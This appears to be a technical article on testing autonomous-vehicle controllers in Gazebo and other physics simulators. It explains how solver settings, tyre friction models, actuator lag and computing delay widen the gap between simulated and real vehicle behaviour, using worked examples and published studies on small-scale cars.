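# Testing autonomous vehicles in Gazebo and similar physics simulators: how well simulated control transfers to real hardware

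## Vehicle controllers, simulators and the reality gap

An autonomous vehicle drives itself with software that reads sensors and sends commands to motors, steering and brakes. Engineers do much of their development and testing in physics simulators, which compute how a virtual car, drone, boat or rover would move in response to those commands. A simulated crash damages nothing, and engineers can repeat a dangerous situation exactly and run many tests at once. Gazebo, an open-source robot simulator that dates from 2002, is among the best known. Simulated tests are useful only to the extent that their results transfer, meaning that a vehicle that behaves well in the simulator also behaves well on the road, in the air or on the water.

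Most of the evidence on transfer is about the controller, the software that turns a desired path or speed into steering, throttle, brake or motor commands.

### One command, from sensors to wheels

In Autoware, an open-source driving system for cars, the controller comes after planning. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) around a gentle left-hand bend, and a van has stopped in the lane ahead. In the layered design of Autoware's *Architecture 1.0*, sensing software first prepares the raw lidar and camera data. Localisation estimates the car's position on a map, and perception detects the van. Planning then computes a trajectory, which is a path with a speed attached to each point. Here the path follows the bend, and the speed drops to zero short of the van. The controller compares that trajectory with the car's measured position and speed and issues a command.

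Autoware's *Control component design* limits the command to general quantities rather than pedal positions: the target angle of the front tyres and how fast it should change, and the target velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration). A "gate" program then clips abnormal values, such as a sudden jump in steering. New commands go out about 33 times a second, so the car in the example travels about 45 cm between commands. On a Lexus RX 450h, an adapter looks up the accelerator or brake pedal position that should produce the target acceleration at the current speed, and the car's own electronics carry it out. On a RoboRacer, a 1:10-scale racing car, a motor driver converts the target speed into motor revolutions and the steering angle into a servo position.

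Four control laws recur in the experiments on transfer. A PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative) sets its output from the present error, the error accumulated so far and the rate at which the error is changing. For speed control,

a = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt,

where a is the commanded acceleration, e the difference between target and measured speed, and the three K values are gains that an engineer tunes.

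Pure pursuit steers the vehicle along the circular arc that joins it to a target point a set distance ahead on the path. Coulter (1992) derived the method geometrically in *Implementation of the Pure Pursuit Path Tracking Algorithm*. If the target lies x metres ahead and y metres to the side, the arc has curvature κ = 2y/(x² + y²), and a car with wheelbase L needs a steering angle of arctan(Lκ). For a small car with a wheelbase of 0.256 m and a target 0.58 m ahead and 0.15 m to the left, the arc has a radius of about 1.2 m and the steering angle is about 12 degrees. *A Scaled Three-Vehicle Platooning Platform* (2026) explains that a distant target gives smooth driving but makes the vehicle cut corners, while a near target improves accuracy but makes the steering oscillate.

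The Stanley controller is named after the car that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, an American desert race for driverless vehicles. It turns the front wheels by the heading error plus a correction for sideways distance from the path: δ = ψ + arctan(k·e/v), where ψ is the heading error, e here is the sideways distance, v is the speed and k is a gain. The controller tends to oscillate on curves because it uses the current error and ignores the path ahead, according to *A Predictive Control Strategy to Offset-Point Tracking for Agricultural Mobile Robots* (2026).

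Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the vehicle to find the sequence of commands that gives the best predicted motion over the next few moments, applies the start of that sequence, then repeats the process. The model can be very simple. Autoware.Auto's *MPC Controller Design* specifies a kinematic bicycle model, which merges each pair of wheels into one and has the tyres roll without slipping. A simulated test of an MPC controller therefore involves two models of the vehicle, one in the controller and one in the simulator. If the simulator's model also leaves out tyre slip, the controller's predictions will be more accurate in simulation than on a road.

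### Gazebo and the message interface

Andrew Howard and his student Nate Koenig began developing Gazebo at the University of Southern California in autumn 2002 to simulate robots outdoors. They chose the name to accompany Stage, an existing two-dimensional simulator, because a gazebo is the closest structure to an outdoor stage. Both simulators belonged to the Player project, whose central program, Player, gave robot software a standard set of interfaces to many kinds of hardware. Either simulator could replace the hardware behind those interfaces. In 2009, John Hsu of the robotics company Willow Garage connected Gazebo to the Robot Operating System (ROS), the open-source framework through which a robot's programs exchange messages. The Open Source Robotics Foundation, later known as Open Robotics, took over Gazebo in 2012.

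The developers then rewrote Gazebo as a collection of separate libraries, which they called Ignition to distinguish it from the original single program. In April 2022, after a trademark obstacle, Open Robotics retired the Ignition name in *A new era for Gazebo*. The new software took the name Gazebo, and the old program is now called Gazebo Classic. Support for Gazebo Classic ended in January 2025. Open Robotics' *Gazebo Classic 11 has reached end-of-life* estimates that 67% of users had moved to the new version by then. The current long-term release, Jetty, is supported until May 2031, according to Gazebo's *Release Notes*.

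"Gazebo" in an older paper usually means Gazebo Classic, which has a different default physics engine from the current Gazebo. The physics engine is the part of a simulator that computes forces, contacts and motion in small time steps. Gazebo Classic used its own modified version of the Open Dynamics Engine (ODE), while the current Gazebo loads engines as plug-ins and normally uses one called DART. A match between simulator and vehicle measured with one engine may therefore not hold with the other.

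ROS also lets one controller drive both a simulated and a physical vehicle. ROS programs publish messages of fixed types on named channels, called topics, and any program can read them. A controller might publish a "Twist" message, which holds a forward speed and a turning rate. A program called ros_gz_bridge translates it into the equivalent Gazebo message for the simulator and carries simulated lidar scans back to ROS. In one Gazebo tutorial, a user sends a virtual vehicle a Twist of 5 m/s forward and 0.1 radians per second to the right, a command to drive in a circle of 50 m radius. On a physical robot, the motor driver reads the same kind of message, so the controller's code need not change.

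Saeed, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Planner-Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation*, followed this principle closely. They ran byte-identical source files for three steering controllers and one path planner in Gazebo and on a QCar, a 1:10-scale car that steers with its front wheels. They had to change only the wrappers that connected the code to two different versions of ROS 2, the current generation of ROS. The simulation ran on a desktop computer, while the car used a small embedded board.

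A shared interface standardizes the format of commands but not how the vehicle responds to them. Autoware's *Vehicle interface design* leaves the accuracy and speed of the response undefined, so a car can comply with the specification and still brake late. The controller may also get more frequent feedback in simulation than on a real vehicle. Autoware's simple planning simulator reports speed and steering 40 times a second, while the design specifies 10. Simulation tests may also leave out some of the vehicle's software. Autoware's launch package for the AWSIM Labs simulator runs the program that converts accelerations into pedal positions, but the package for Autoware's sample vehicle runs no vehicle-interface program, so tests with it cannot reveal errors in the table used for that conversion.

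Gazebo is a general-purpose tool, and engineers often choose something more specialised.

| Simulator | Main purpose | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| Gazebo | Robots of all kinds, including cars, drones and boats | ODE by default in Gazebo Classic; DART by default in the current version |
| CARLA | City driving with traffic, cameras and lidar | Vehicle physics of the Unreal game engine |
| Webots | Mobile robots in research and teaching | Modified version of ODE |
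| Chrono | Detailed vehicle dynamics, including soft ground | Own multibody engine with tyre and soil models |
| CarMaker | Commercial development and testing of road vehicles | Own real-time model of suspension, steering, tyres and brakes |
| Isaac Sim | Robot training and synthetic sensor data | NVIDIA's PhysX, which can run on graphics processors |

CARLA is strongest at simulating what a car's sensors detect, while Chrono and CarMaker model the car's motion in most detail. Testing whether a car will stop in time on a wet road requires a precise tyre model, which is of little use for testing whether a camera system will detect a van.

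### Kinds of test

In an open-loop test, the commands are fixed in advance. An engineer might record the steering and throttle from a real drive, replay them in the simulator and compare the two paths. This is a severe test of the vehicle model because nothing corrects its errors. A one-degree heading error puts the simulated car 1.7 m to the side after 100 m. In a closed-loop test, the controller adjusts its commands in response to the vehicle's measured motion. This feedback removes much of the error, so two vehicles with quite different dynamics may follow almost the same path, and a good match can hide a poor vehicle model. The match can also break down abruptly, since a little extra delay in the loop can turn steady corrections into oscillation.

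A vehicle can combine closed-loop and open-loop control. In tests by Saeed and colleagues, the QCar adjusted its steering based on its measured position, but did not adjust its throttle based on its measured speed. When commanded to drive at 0.35 m/s, the real car drove at 0.40 to 0.67 m/s. The simulated car kept exactly to its commanded speed.

Test set-ups also differ in which parts are real. In a software-in-the-loop test, the driving software runs against a fully simulated vehicle and surroundings. A hardware-in-the-loop test connects a real controller, computer or sensor to a simulated vehicle or surroundings, which can expose timing and wiring faults that a test run only on a desktop computer would miss. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a real car moves on a track while all or most of its sensor input is simulated, so it physically brakes for simulated obstacles. In a mixed-reality test,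 the car uses its real sensors, and software inserts simulated objects, such as a van, into their data.

Authors do not use these labels consistently. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a mapping of 235 studies, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out that the labels do not specify which components are simulated. They recommend considering six components separately: the road and weather, the other road users, perception, localisation, actuation, and the computer with its driving software. They also caution that physical tests on small-scale cars do not by themselves establish anything about full-size ones.

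### The reality gap

The reality gap is the difference between what happens in a simulation and in the corresponding real situation. The actuation gap is the part that comes from vehicle dynamics, motors, steering and brakes. Hardware lag causes some of this gap. The QCar's steering has a time constant of 0.16 seconds, so the wheels complete about 63% of a commanded turn in that time. Saeed and colleagues built this lag into their Gazebo model but left the speed response ideal. On full-size cars, some of the response also depends on the manufacturer's systems. Autoware is designed for vehicles with anti-lock brakes and stability control, which act outside the driving software and would have to be simulated separately.

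The perception gap is the part of the reality gap caused by differences between simulated and real sensors. It affects control whenever the controller receives a wrong or late position. Saeed and colleagues kept it small with a motion-capture system, in which laboratory cameras track markers on the car. Given the measured delay in retrieving positions, the reported position was only about 3 to 12 mm behind the car. Some differences fit neither of these two parts. For instance, a slow on-board computer may deliver the right command too late even when the sensors and brakes are modelled perfectly.

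The same gap between simulation and reality can change the result of one test and not another. In the car and van example, suppose the simulated brakes act instantly and slow the car at 6 m/s², so it stops from 15 m/s in 18.75 m (v²/2a). If the real brakes are just as strong but take 0.2 seconds to act, the real car travels another 3 m first and needs 21.75 m. Both cars stop in time if braking starts 25 m from the van, but if it starts at 20 m, the simulated car stops in time and the real one hits the van. Passing a test in simulation but failing it on hardware is called false confidence. The opposite error, failing in simulation but passing on hardware, is a false alarm. This would happen if the simulated road were too slippery and allowed only 4 m/s². The simulated car would then need 28 m to stop and would hit a van 25 m away, while the real car would stop in time.

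False alarms waste engineers' time on defects that exist only in the simulator, but they tend to come to light once someone repeats the failed test on a vehicle. False confidence is harder to catch, because teams have much less reason to use track time on tests that passed in simulation than on tests that failed. A team that repeats only the failures on the track will never measure how often its simulated passes are wrong.

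### Four uses of simulated results

Whether a simulator is good enough depends on the conclusion being drawn from it. Finding failures is the least demanding use, because the simulator only has to produce candidates. Even a fairly crude simulator can be useful for this if enough of the failures it finds also occur on hardware, so testers need to measure that share. A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety, because the simulator may not model the effect that causes them.

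To compare versions of a controller, a simulator must rank them correctly, but its absolute numbers can be wrong. An error that affects every version equally does not change the ranking, but errors often affect some versions more than others. Saeed and colleagues cite a study by Kong and colleagues, who compared pure pursuit with two predictive controllers in a simulator and on a 1:10-scale racing car. Pure pursuit did best on the car, contrary to the simulated ranking, and Kong and colleagues attributed this to the predictive controllers' computation time. Saeed and colleagues also cite a study by Kadian and colleagues, who tested nine navigation programs on an indoor robot and in a scanned replica of its laboratory. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect linear match, and nine pairs of programs ranked in the opposite order on the real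 robot. Adjusting the simulator's parameters raised the correlation to 0.844, which is encouraging, but revealing the problem required results from the real robot.

A correct ranking isn't enough to judge whether a system meets a fixed requirement, because the best of five controllers may still hit the van. The simulator's error has to be smaller than the margin by which the system passes, and testers need to have measured that error on hardware under similar conditions. If track tests show that a simulator understates stopping distance by up to 3 m, a simulated stop 6 m short of the van supports a pass, but a stop 1 m short does not. Lambertenghi and colleagues stress that reducing a discrepancy, or adding real components to a test, does not by itself show that simulated and physical verdicts agree.

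The most demanding use of simulation is estimating risk in service, such as the number of crashes per million kilometres. Road testing alone is a poor way to obtain this figure. Lambertenghi and colleagues estimate that demonstrating a human-like fatality rate would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving, and a software change can require new evidence. Simulation can cover that distance, but it can't supply everything the estimate needs. Expected crashes are the sum, over all situations, of how often each situation arises multiplied by the chance that the vehicle crashes in it. A simulator can help estimate the chance of a crash, but the frequencies have to come from observing real traffic. If a team invents them, the result will look precise but have little basis. Accuracy matters most in the rare, violent situations that account for much of the harm, such as emergency braking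 on ice, but engineers have the fewest hardware measurements for checking the simulator in those situations.

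## How a physics simulator computes vehicle motion, and what it leaves out

A physics engine repeats a short calculation at every time step, which often lasts a millisecond. The simulated motion can differ from a real vehicle's because the engine solves its equations only approximately, and because the equations may describe a simpler vehicle than the real one. In ordinary driving, the second error is usually much larger.

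### One time step

In ODE, the default engine of Gazebo Classic, a car is a set of rigid bodies, such as a chassis and four wheels, connected by joints. Each step starts from the forces on each body, including gravity and motor torques. Collision detection then finds the points where bodies touch and returns each point's position, the direction perpendicular to the surface, and how deeply the two shapes overlap. According to ODE's *Manual*, the simulation places a temporary joint at every contact point, takes the step, and then deletes those joints.

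The hard part is finding the forces that hold the joints together and keep the wheels out of the road. Hsu and Peters, in *Extending Open Dynamics Engine for the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge*, set out the equations for a version of ODE that they adapted for a 2013 competition, in which teams controlled a simulated humanoid robot in Gazebo. The equation of motion is

M·dv/dt = E + Jᵀλ,

where v lists the linear and angular velocities of all the bodies, M holds their masses and moments of inertia, and E holds the applied forces and torques. The matrix J converts the velocities of the bodies into velocities at the joints and contacts, and λ stands for the unknown joint and contact forces. At a joint, Jv must be zero, so a wheel cannot leave its axle. At a contact, Jv must be zero or positive, so a wheel can lift off the road but cannot sink into it.

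Replacing the acceleration with the change in velocity over a step of length h gives a set of linear equations for the forces:

(J M⁻¹ Jᵀ)λ = c/h − J(v/h + M⁻¹E),

where c is the required velocity at each joint or contact, normally zero. Take a single wheel that carries 400 kg and stands still on a level road. The applied force is the weight, 3,924 N downwards, and the equation gives an upward contact force of the same size. If the wheel is already moving upwards at 1 m/s, the equation gives a large negative force, as if the road were holding the wheel down. A road can't pull, so the solver sets that force to zero.

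Integration comes last. The engine computes the new velocities and uses them to move the bodies:

v_new = v + h·M⁻¹(E + Jᵀλ), and x_new = x + h·v_new.

This method treats velocity as constant within a step, so its error grows in proportion to the step length. A car braking from 15 m/s at 6 m/s² should stop in 18.75 m. The method's answer is too short by vh/2, where v is the initial speed and h is the step length. That is 7.5 mm with a 1 ms step and 7.5 cm with a 10 ms step. According to ODE's manual, the engine should not be used for quantitative engineering until it has a more accurate integrator. For smooth braking that advice looks overcautious, since an error of a few millimetres is far smaller than the uncertainty in the brakes.

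Strong damping can make a simulation unstable. Suppose a damper of strength b slows a mass m, and the engine updates the velocity v every time step h. An engine that computes the damping force from the old velocity (an explicit method) gets v_new = v(1 − bh/m). If bh/m is greater than 2, the velocity reverses and grows at every step, and the simulation "explodes". An engine that uses the new velocity (an implicit method) gets v_new = v/(1 + bh/m), which always shrinks. The small, light wheels of a model car are prone to this instability because their inertia is so low. Peters and Hsu (2014), in *Comparison of Rigid Body Dynamic Simulators for Robotic Simulation in Gazebo*, list joint damping as implicit in DART and explicit in Bullet, another engine. Gazebo's modified ODE offers both.

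### Solver iterations and softened contacts

ODE can solve for the forces in two ways. The direct method is more accurate, but its computing time grows with the cube of the number of constraints. The faster method, QuickStep, adjusts the forces in repeated sweeps through the constraints and stops after a fixed number of sweeps, whether or not the forces have settled. ODE's default is 20 sweeps, while Gazebo Classic uses 50 with a time step of 1 ms, according to the settings in Bosch Research's *physics engines*.

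QuickStep converges slowly when a joint connects a very light body to a very heavy one. Hsu and Peters showed this with a double pendulum whose links differed in inertia by a factor of more than 6,000. With a 1 ms step and 50 iterations, the links made full rotations about an axis that the joints should have locked. Shifting some inertia from one link to the other at each step held the error to 0.001 radians. A car model can have the same problem if an almost massless steering link connects a heavy chassis to a wheel. ODE's documentation also lists high-friction contacts and motors as causes of poor accuracy with QuickStep, and a car has both at every driven wheel.

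Some ways of keeping the solver stable change the simulated machine. Hsu and Peters added damping to the robot's joints partly for this reason, and chose the values by rough estimate. In a vehicle model, extra damping at the wheels would act as drag that the real vehicle does not have.

Numerical errors also let bodies sink into each other, so the engine pushes them apart. ODE's error reduction parameter (ERP) sets the share of the overlap the engine tries to remove in each step. With the default of 0.2 and a 1 ms step, a wheel that starts 1 cm inside the road gets an upward velocity of 0.2 × 0.01 m / 0.001 s = 2 m/s. In standard ODE, the wheel keeps that velocity and jumps about 20 cm. Hsu and Peters removed this false energy by solving the equations twice, once with the correction to update positions and once without it to update velocities.

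A second parameter, constraint force mixing (CFM), softens a contact so that it gives way under load. Together the two parameters are equivalent to a spring of stiffness k and a damper of strength d:

ERP = hk/(hk + d), and CFM = 1/(hk + d).

A tyre with a vertical stiffness of 200,000 N/m and damping of 2,000 N·s/m needs an ERP of 0.091 and a CFM of 0.00045 at a 1 ms step. Both values depend on the step length. If an engineer doubles the step to save computing time without recalculating them, the spring becomes half as stiff, and a tyre carrying 4,000 N sinks 4 cm instead of 2 cm.

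### Gazebo's engines and how they compare

ODE tracks every body separately and adds constraints to hold the bodies together. A car with a chassis, four wheels and two steering knuckles has 42 velocities and 30 joint constraints. DART, the default engine in current Gazebo, describes the same car by the motion of its chassis and the angles of its joints. This takes only 12 velocities and keeps the wheels from drifting off their axles, but the contacts with the road still need a solver.

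The choice of physics engine can change what a command does. Gazebo's *Physics simulation concepts* describes a demonstration in which DART drives a car by applying forces at its joints, while TPE, a simpler engine, sets the car's velocity directly. A test of whether the wheels have enough grip to reach the commanded speed would therefore be meaningless with TPE.

Gazebo's developers are also adding MuJoCo, an engine built for robotics. Minutes of the project's management committee (Gazebo PMC, 2026) record a first version with basic capabilities in March 2026. By August, the committee had found that joint velocity commands behave differently in MuJoCo than in DART or Bullet. MuJoCo uses a proportional controller, and the team decided to document the difference instead of making the engines match. Under plain proportional control, a wheel pushing against a load settles below its commanded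 speed. Results can also change within a single engine. In 2026 Gazebo's developers upgraded DART in the Jetty release for Ubuntu to fix an important bug in joint position limits, which modellers commonly use to set how far the front wheels can turn.

Published comparisons of physics engines mostly measure speed and numerical consistency. Peters and Hsu simulated a stack of boxes with very unequal inertias. Simulating one second took 0.4 seconds in ODE, 0.5 in Bullet, 1.1 in DART and more than 100 in Simbody, an engine from biomechanics. In *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics*, Erez, Tassa and Todorov ran identical models in five engines and measured how many steps per second each could compute.

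| Engine | Hand grasping an object | Falling humanoid | Five-link chain | 27 falling capsules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | 6.5 | 14.5 | 243.2 | 3.6 |
| ODE | 6 | 9.1 | 36 | 23.7 |
| Havok | 3.7 | 5 | 23.8 | 6.2 |
| PhysX | 3 | 3.8 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| Bullet | 2.9 | 4.8 | 22.8 | 4.4 |

To measure accuracy, Erez and his co-authors ran each engine with a time step of 1/64 ms and used the result as that engine's own reference. They then lengthened the step, up to 32 ms, and measured how far the bodies strayed from the reference. MuJoCo was more accurate than the others by orders of magnitude. Erez and his co-authors develop MuJoCo, which they acknowledge. They also restricted the test to hinge joints, simple shapes and basic friction, so it has little relevance to tyres.

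A physics engine can match its own reference exactly and still mispredict how a real car moves. Erez and colleagues deliberately left modeling errors out of their comparison. Peters and Hsu found that a walking robot followed similar paths in different engines, but concluded that it was hard to say more without validation. Neither comparison includes measured impacts or rolling wheels.

### Friction at a point and the forces of a tyre

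Robot simulators usually treat the contact between wheel and road as Coulomb friction. The surfaces stick until the sideways force reaches a limit, and then they slide:

|F_T| ≤ μ|F_N|,

where F_T is the friction force, F_N the force pressing the surfaces together and μ the friction coefficient. This is a reasonable description of a crate on a floor. A tyre is flexible, though, and it has to deform to produce a sideways force. It therefore travels in a slightly different direction from the one in which it points, and the angle between the two is the slip angle α. At small angles the force is proportional to α, and the ratio between them is the cornering stiffness. Further on, the curve flattens, peaks and falls slightly.

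Vehicle engineers commonly fit this curve with Pacejka's Magic Formula. The name reflects the fact that the formula fits tyre measurements well without deriving from the physics of rubber:

F = D·sin(C·arctan(Bα − E(Bα − arctan(Bα)))).

D is the peak force, and B, C and E set the slope and shape of the curve. The table uses illustrative values for a car tyre carrying 4,000 N on a road with μ = 1 (B = 10 per radian, C = 1.5, D = 4,000 N, E = 0).

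| Slip angle | Coulomb contact | Linear tyre | Magic Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | Anything up to 4,000 N | 0 N | 0 N |
| 2° | 4,000 N | 2,090 N | 1,930 N |
| 5° | 4,000 N | 5,240 N | 3,520 N |
| 10° | 4,000 N | 10,470 N | 4,000 N |
| 20° | 4,000 N | 20,940 N | 3,730 N |

A simulated car whose wheels use Coulomb friction goes exactly where they point until it suddenly breaks away. A real car starts to run wide much earlier and more gradually, which gives the controller some warning. A linear tyre model is accurate for gentle driving but puts no limit on the tyre's force, so at a slip angle of 10 degrees it produces more than two and a half times the force the road can supply.

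Braking and cornering also draw on the same grip. The friction circle expresses this as

√(F_x² + F_y²) ≤ μF_z,

where F_x is the braking or driving force, F_y the sideways force and F_z the load on the tyre. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, used a μ of 0.9 for clear weather and 0.6 for rain in the CARLA simulator. At 0.9, a car can accelerate in any direction at up to 8.8 m/s², so braking at 6 m/s² leaves 6.5 m/s² for cornering. At 0.6 the limit is 5.9 m/s², and the car cannot brake at 6 m/s² even in a straight line.

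To save computing time, ODE replaces the circular friction limit with separate limits in two perpendicular directions, which turns the friction cone into a pyramid. If one of those directions lies along the wheel, the simulated car on the dry road can brake at 6 m/s² and still corner at the full 8.8 m/s². The combined acceleration is 10.7 m/s², about 21% more than the road allows. The excess peaks at 41% when the combined acceleration is at 45 degrees to both directions. A controller that brakes hard in a bend could therefore pass its test only because the simulator gives it too much grip.

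Gazebo has a wheel-slip plug-in that makes the wheel's contact with the ground more like a tyre's. It lets the wheel slip in proportion to the force on it, separately along and across the wheel. The user supplies a slip compliance and an estimate of the load. For the tyre in the table, the compliance is 4,000/60,000, or about 0.067. The result is close to the linear tyre with a cut-off at the Coulomb limit. The load estimate is fixed, so the tyre's stiffness stays the same when braking shifts weight onto the front wheels.

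Gazebo's Ackermann steering plug-in uses geometry to convert a speed and a turning command into wheel speeds and a steering angle for each front wheel. The angles differ because the inner wheel follows a tighter circle than the outer one and has to point further inwards. For a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 m and a track width of 1.6 m on a turn of 20 m radius, the inner wheel's angle is 8.0 degrees and the outer wheel's is 7.4 degrees. The plug-in does not include a tyre curve, engine or brake system.

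Specialised vehicle-dynamics programs such as CarMaker model much of what general physics simulators leave out. They typically compute how the suspension tilts each wheel, how weight moves between the wheels, and how braking reduces a tyre's cornering force. They can also include the delay while a tyre builds up force, which lasts for roughly half a metre of rolling, or about 33 ms at 15 m/s. They need measurements of the particular car and its tyres, because a detailed model with guessed parameters may be no better than a simple one.

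Chandra Shekar and colleagues compared the CARLA simulator with an instrumented Mini Cooper S in J-turns, in which a car reverses at speed and spins through 180 degrees. Heading change, sideslip (the angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel) and yaw rate relative to speed matched between simulation and reality, but the indicators of force and body roll did not. A simulator can apparently reproduce how a car turns and slides in a violent manoeuvre while getting the forces wrong, so accurate heading results would not show how close the car came to rolling over.

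### The kinematic and dynamic single-track models

The kinematic bicycle model, also called the kinematic single-track model, consists of three equations:

dx/dt = v·cos ψ, dy/dt = v·sin ψ, dψ/dt = (v/L)·tan δ,

where x and y give the position of the rear axle, ψ is the heading, v the speed, L the wheelbase and δ the steering angle. The model contains no mass and no tyre forces. The dynamic version, in the form that Chandra Shekar and colleagues give, adds both:

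m(dv_y/dt + vr) = F_f + F_r, and I·dr/dt = aF_f − bF_r.

Here v_y is the sideways velocity, r the yaw rate (how fast the heading changes), I the car's resistance to yaw, and a and b the distances from the centre of gravity to the front and rear axles. The axle forces F_f and F_r depend on the slip angles α_f = δ − β − ar/v and α_r = −β + br/v, where β is the sideslip angle. With linear tyres of cornering stiffness C_f and C_r per axle, a steady turn gives

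r = vδ/(L + Kv²), with K = (m/L)(b/C_f − a/C_r).

For small steering angles, the kinematic model is the same formula with K set to zero, so its error grows with speed through the term Kv². A 1,600 kg car with a = 1.2 m, b = 1.5 m and a stiffness of 120,000 N/rad at each axle turns about 1% less than the kinematic model predicts at 5 m/s, 5% less at 10 m/s, 11% less at 15 m/s and 33% less at 30 m/s. The kinematic model is therefore adequate for parking and slow urban driving, but it becomes doubtful somewhere between 10 and 15 m/s (36 to 54 km/h) if the conclusion depends on the exact path.

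Lateral acceleration separately limits where the kinematic model is valid. A common rule of thumb is to trust it up to about half the available grip, or roughly 4.4 m/s² on a dry road with μ = 0.9 and 2.9 m/s² in rain with μ = 0.6. The tyre table roughly agrees, since at half the grip the slip angle is about 2 degrees and the linear tyre is still within about 8% of the Magic Formula. Above that limit, a simulation needs the dynamic model and a realistic tyre curve. The dynamic model is unreliable near standstill because it divides by speed to calculate slip angles, so some simulators switch to the kinematic model there.

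Tests on small, slow vehicles rarely get near these limits. In the experiment by Saeed and colleagues, the QCar drove at no more than 0.67 m/s and its tightest turn had a radius of 0.5 m, which requires a lateral acceleration of only 0.9 m/s². Good agreement with Gazebo under those conditions is useful evidence about steering geometry and timing, but it can't validate a tyre model at the limit of grip.

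### What default models omit

A simulated part usually has only the imperfections that someone has included in its model. In one of Gazebo's demonstrations, a pendulum swings forever because its model file specifies no joint friction. A simulated vehicle will likewise coast too far if its model specifies no friction in the wheel joints.

Simulated motors are often more capable than real ones. Hsu and Peters gave each robot joint a maximum torque and a maximum speed but did not link the two. A typical electric motor has less torque available as its speed rises, so the simulated motor can still produce high torque at a speed where the real one can produce almost none. They also left out static friction, the extra resistance a joint has to overcome before it starts to move. A real motor's speed also depends on battery voltage. If the voltage drops by 10%, the unloaded top speed of a simple direct-current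 motor drops by about 10%, and a vehicle with open-loop throttle slows down during the test session.

A real car's steering responds late and has some play. Patnaik and colleagues, cited by Saeed and colleagues, compared five kinds of controller in simulation and on a passenger car at only 10 km/h. They attributed the differences between the two to delayed steering response, the car's inability to make small steering adjustments, and steering and tyre dynamics missing from the model. Small adjustments matter because a controller makes them constantly. If play in the mechanism leaves the front wheels 1 degree off their target, a car with a 2.7 m wheelbase travelling at 15 m/s drifts about 0.7 m sideways within a second.

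A basic car model also has wheels fixed directly to the chassis and a flat driving surface with one friction coefficient. Without suspension, the body can't dive under braking or bounce on a bump, and the uniform surface leaves out changes in grip from wet patches or gravel. Engineers can measure many of these properties on a real vehicle and fit the model to them, although surface friction may change before the next test. Models of drones and boats must also include forces from air and water.

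A simulation can also understate computing delay, because a desktop may calculate a command in a fraction of the time that the vehicle's own board needs. This hardly mattered for the geometric controllers in Saeed and colleagues' test, which took less than 0.5 ms on average on the QCar's board. With heavier software, the simulator's clock can make the delay look shorter than it is. If Gazebo runs at half real speed, only 50 ms of simulated time pass while a controller takes 100 ms to compute a command. The simulated car therefore gets its commands earlier than the real one would, and how much earlier can vary from run to run with the load on the computer.

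### How delay destabilises a controller

Lag in steering, messages and computing all has the same effect: the controller corrects an error that has already changed. Suppose a car weaves from side to side at a frequency of ω radians per second. A delay of T seconds shifts each correction by

phase lost = ωT radians, or ωT × 57.3 degrees.

A delay of 0.2 s adds 23 degrees of phase lag when a vehicle weaves at 2 rad/s, completing one weave about every three seconds. At 5 rad/s, where each weave takes 1.3 seconds, the same delay adds 57 degrees.

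A control loop's phase margin is the additional phase lag it can tolerate before it becomes unstable. Engineers measure it at the crossover frequency, where a deviation produces a correction of equal size. When the margin is zero, each correction arrives just late enough to keep the vehicle weaving, and when it is negative, the weaving grows.

Suppose a steering controller has a phase margin of 50 degrees in a simulator without delay, and the real car has a delay of 0.2 s. If the crossover frequency is 2 rad/s, the delay reduces the margin to 27 degrees, and the real car wobbles but settles. If it is 5 rad/s, the margin falls to −7 degrees and the real car is unstable. The first loop stays stable with delays up to 0.44 s, and the second up to 0.17 s. Tuning in a delay-free simulator makes this failure more likely, because higher gains make the simulated car follow its path more closely but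 also raise the crossover frequency.

Small lags add up. At 5 rad/s, the 0.16 s lag of the QCar's steering servo adds arctan(5 × 0.16), or 39 degrees, of phase lag. The car's controllers issue 20 commands a second and hold each one for 50 ms, which on average acts like a 25 ms delay and adds another 7 degrees. The motion-capture delay of about 9 ms adds almost 3 degrees. The total is about 48 degrees, nearly the whole margin in the example. The servo's lag also weakens its response to fast commands, which lowers the crossover frequency and recovers some of the lost margin, but a pure delay does not. Saeed and colleagues included the servo lag in Gazebo and used the same command rate there, so their simulation lacked only the motion-capture delay, the smallest of the three effects.

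### Why feedback corrects some errors and amplifies others

Feedback reduces the effect of an error in the vehicle model by a factor that depends on the loop gain G, the size and timing of the correction that a deviation produces. For small errors,

relative error in the vehicle's response ≈ relative error in the model × 1/|1 + G|.

For slow changes, such as holding a speed on a long hill, the feedback loop's gain, G, can be large. If G is 9, a 20% error in the simulated engine's strength causes about a 2% error in the car's speed response.

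Near the crossover frequency, the correction is as large as the deviation but arrives late, and the factor can exceed 1. With a phase margin of 50 degrees, the factor is 1.2, so a 20% model error becomes 24%. With the 27 degrees that remained after the delay in the example above, it is 2.1, and the same error becomes 43%. As the margin approaches zero, the factor grows without limit. An engineer can therefore predict slow path-following with a rough model of mass and engine power, but needs accurate timing to predict a fast swerve.

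Feedback control can compensate for a simulator's errors or amplify them, and earlier experiments show both. Erez and colleagues cite an engine comparison in which the SIMBICON walking controller was so robust that the choice between ODE, Bullet, Havok and Vortex made little difference. Saeed and colleagues cite tests by Dominguez and colleagues at up to 90 km/h, in which the Stanley controller was slightly more accurate on the real vehicle. In simulation, it became unstable above 25 km/h with its low-speed settings and needed separate tuning. The mismatch made the simulated vehicle look worse than the real one, so amplified errors can cause false alarms as well as false confidence.

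Feedback also has no effect once an actuator reaches its limit. If the tyres are already using all their grip, steering further produces no more cornering force, and the car's path depends on the friction in the model. The controller can't correct an error in its own measurements either. If the localisation system places the car 20 cm too far to the left, a well-tuned controller will hold it 20 cm too far to the right.

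## The same controller in simulation and on small cars and robots

Engineers can run the same software on the same task in simulation and on hardware to find out whether feedback hides or magnifies the simulator's errors. Small vehicles suit these comparisons because they fit in a laboratory and do little damage when they crash.

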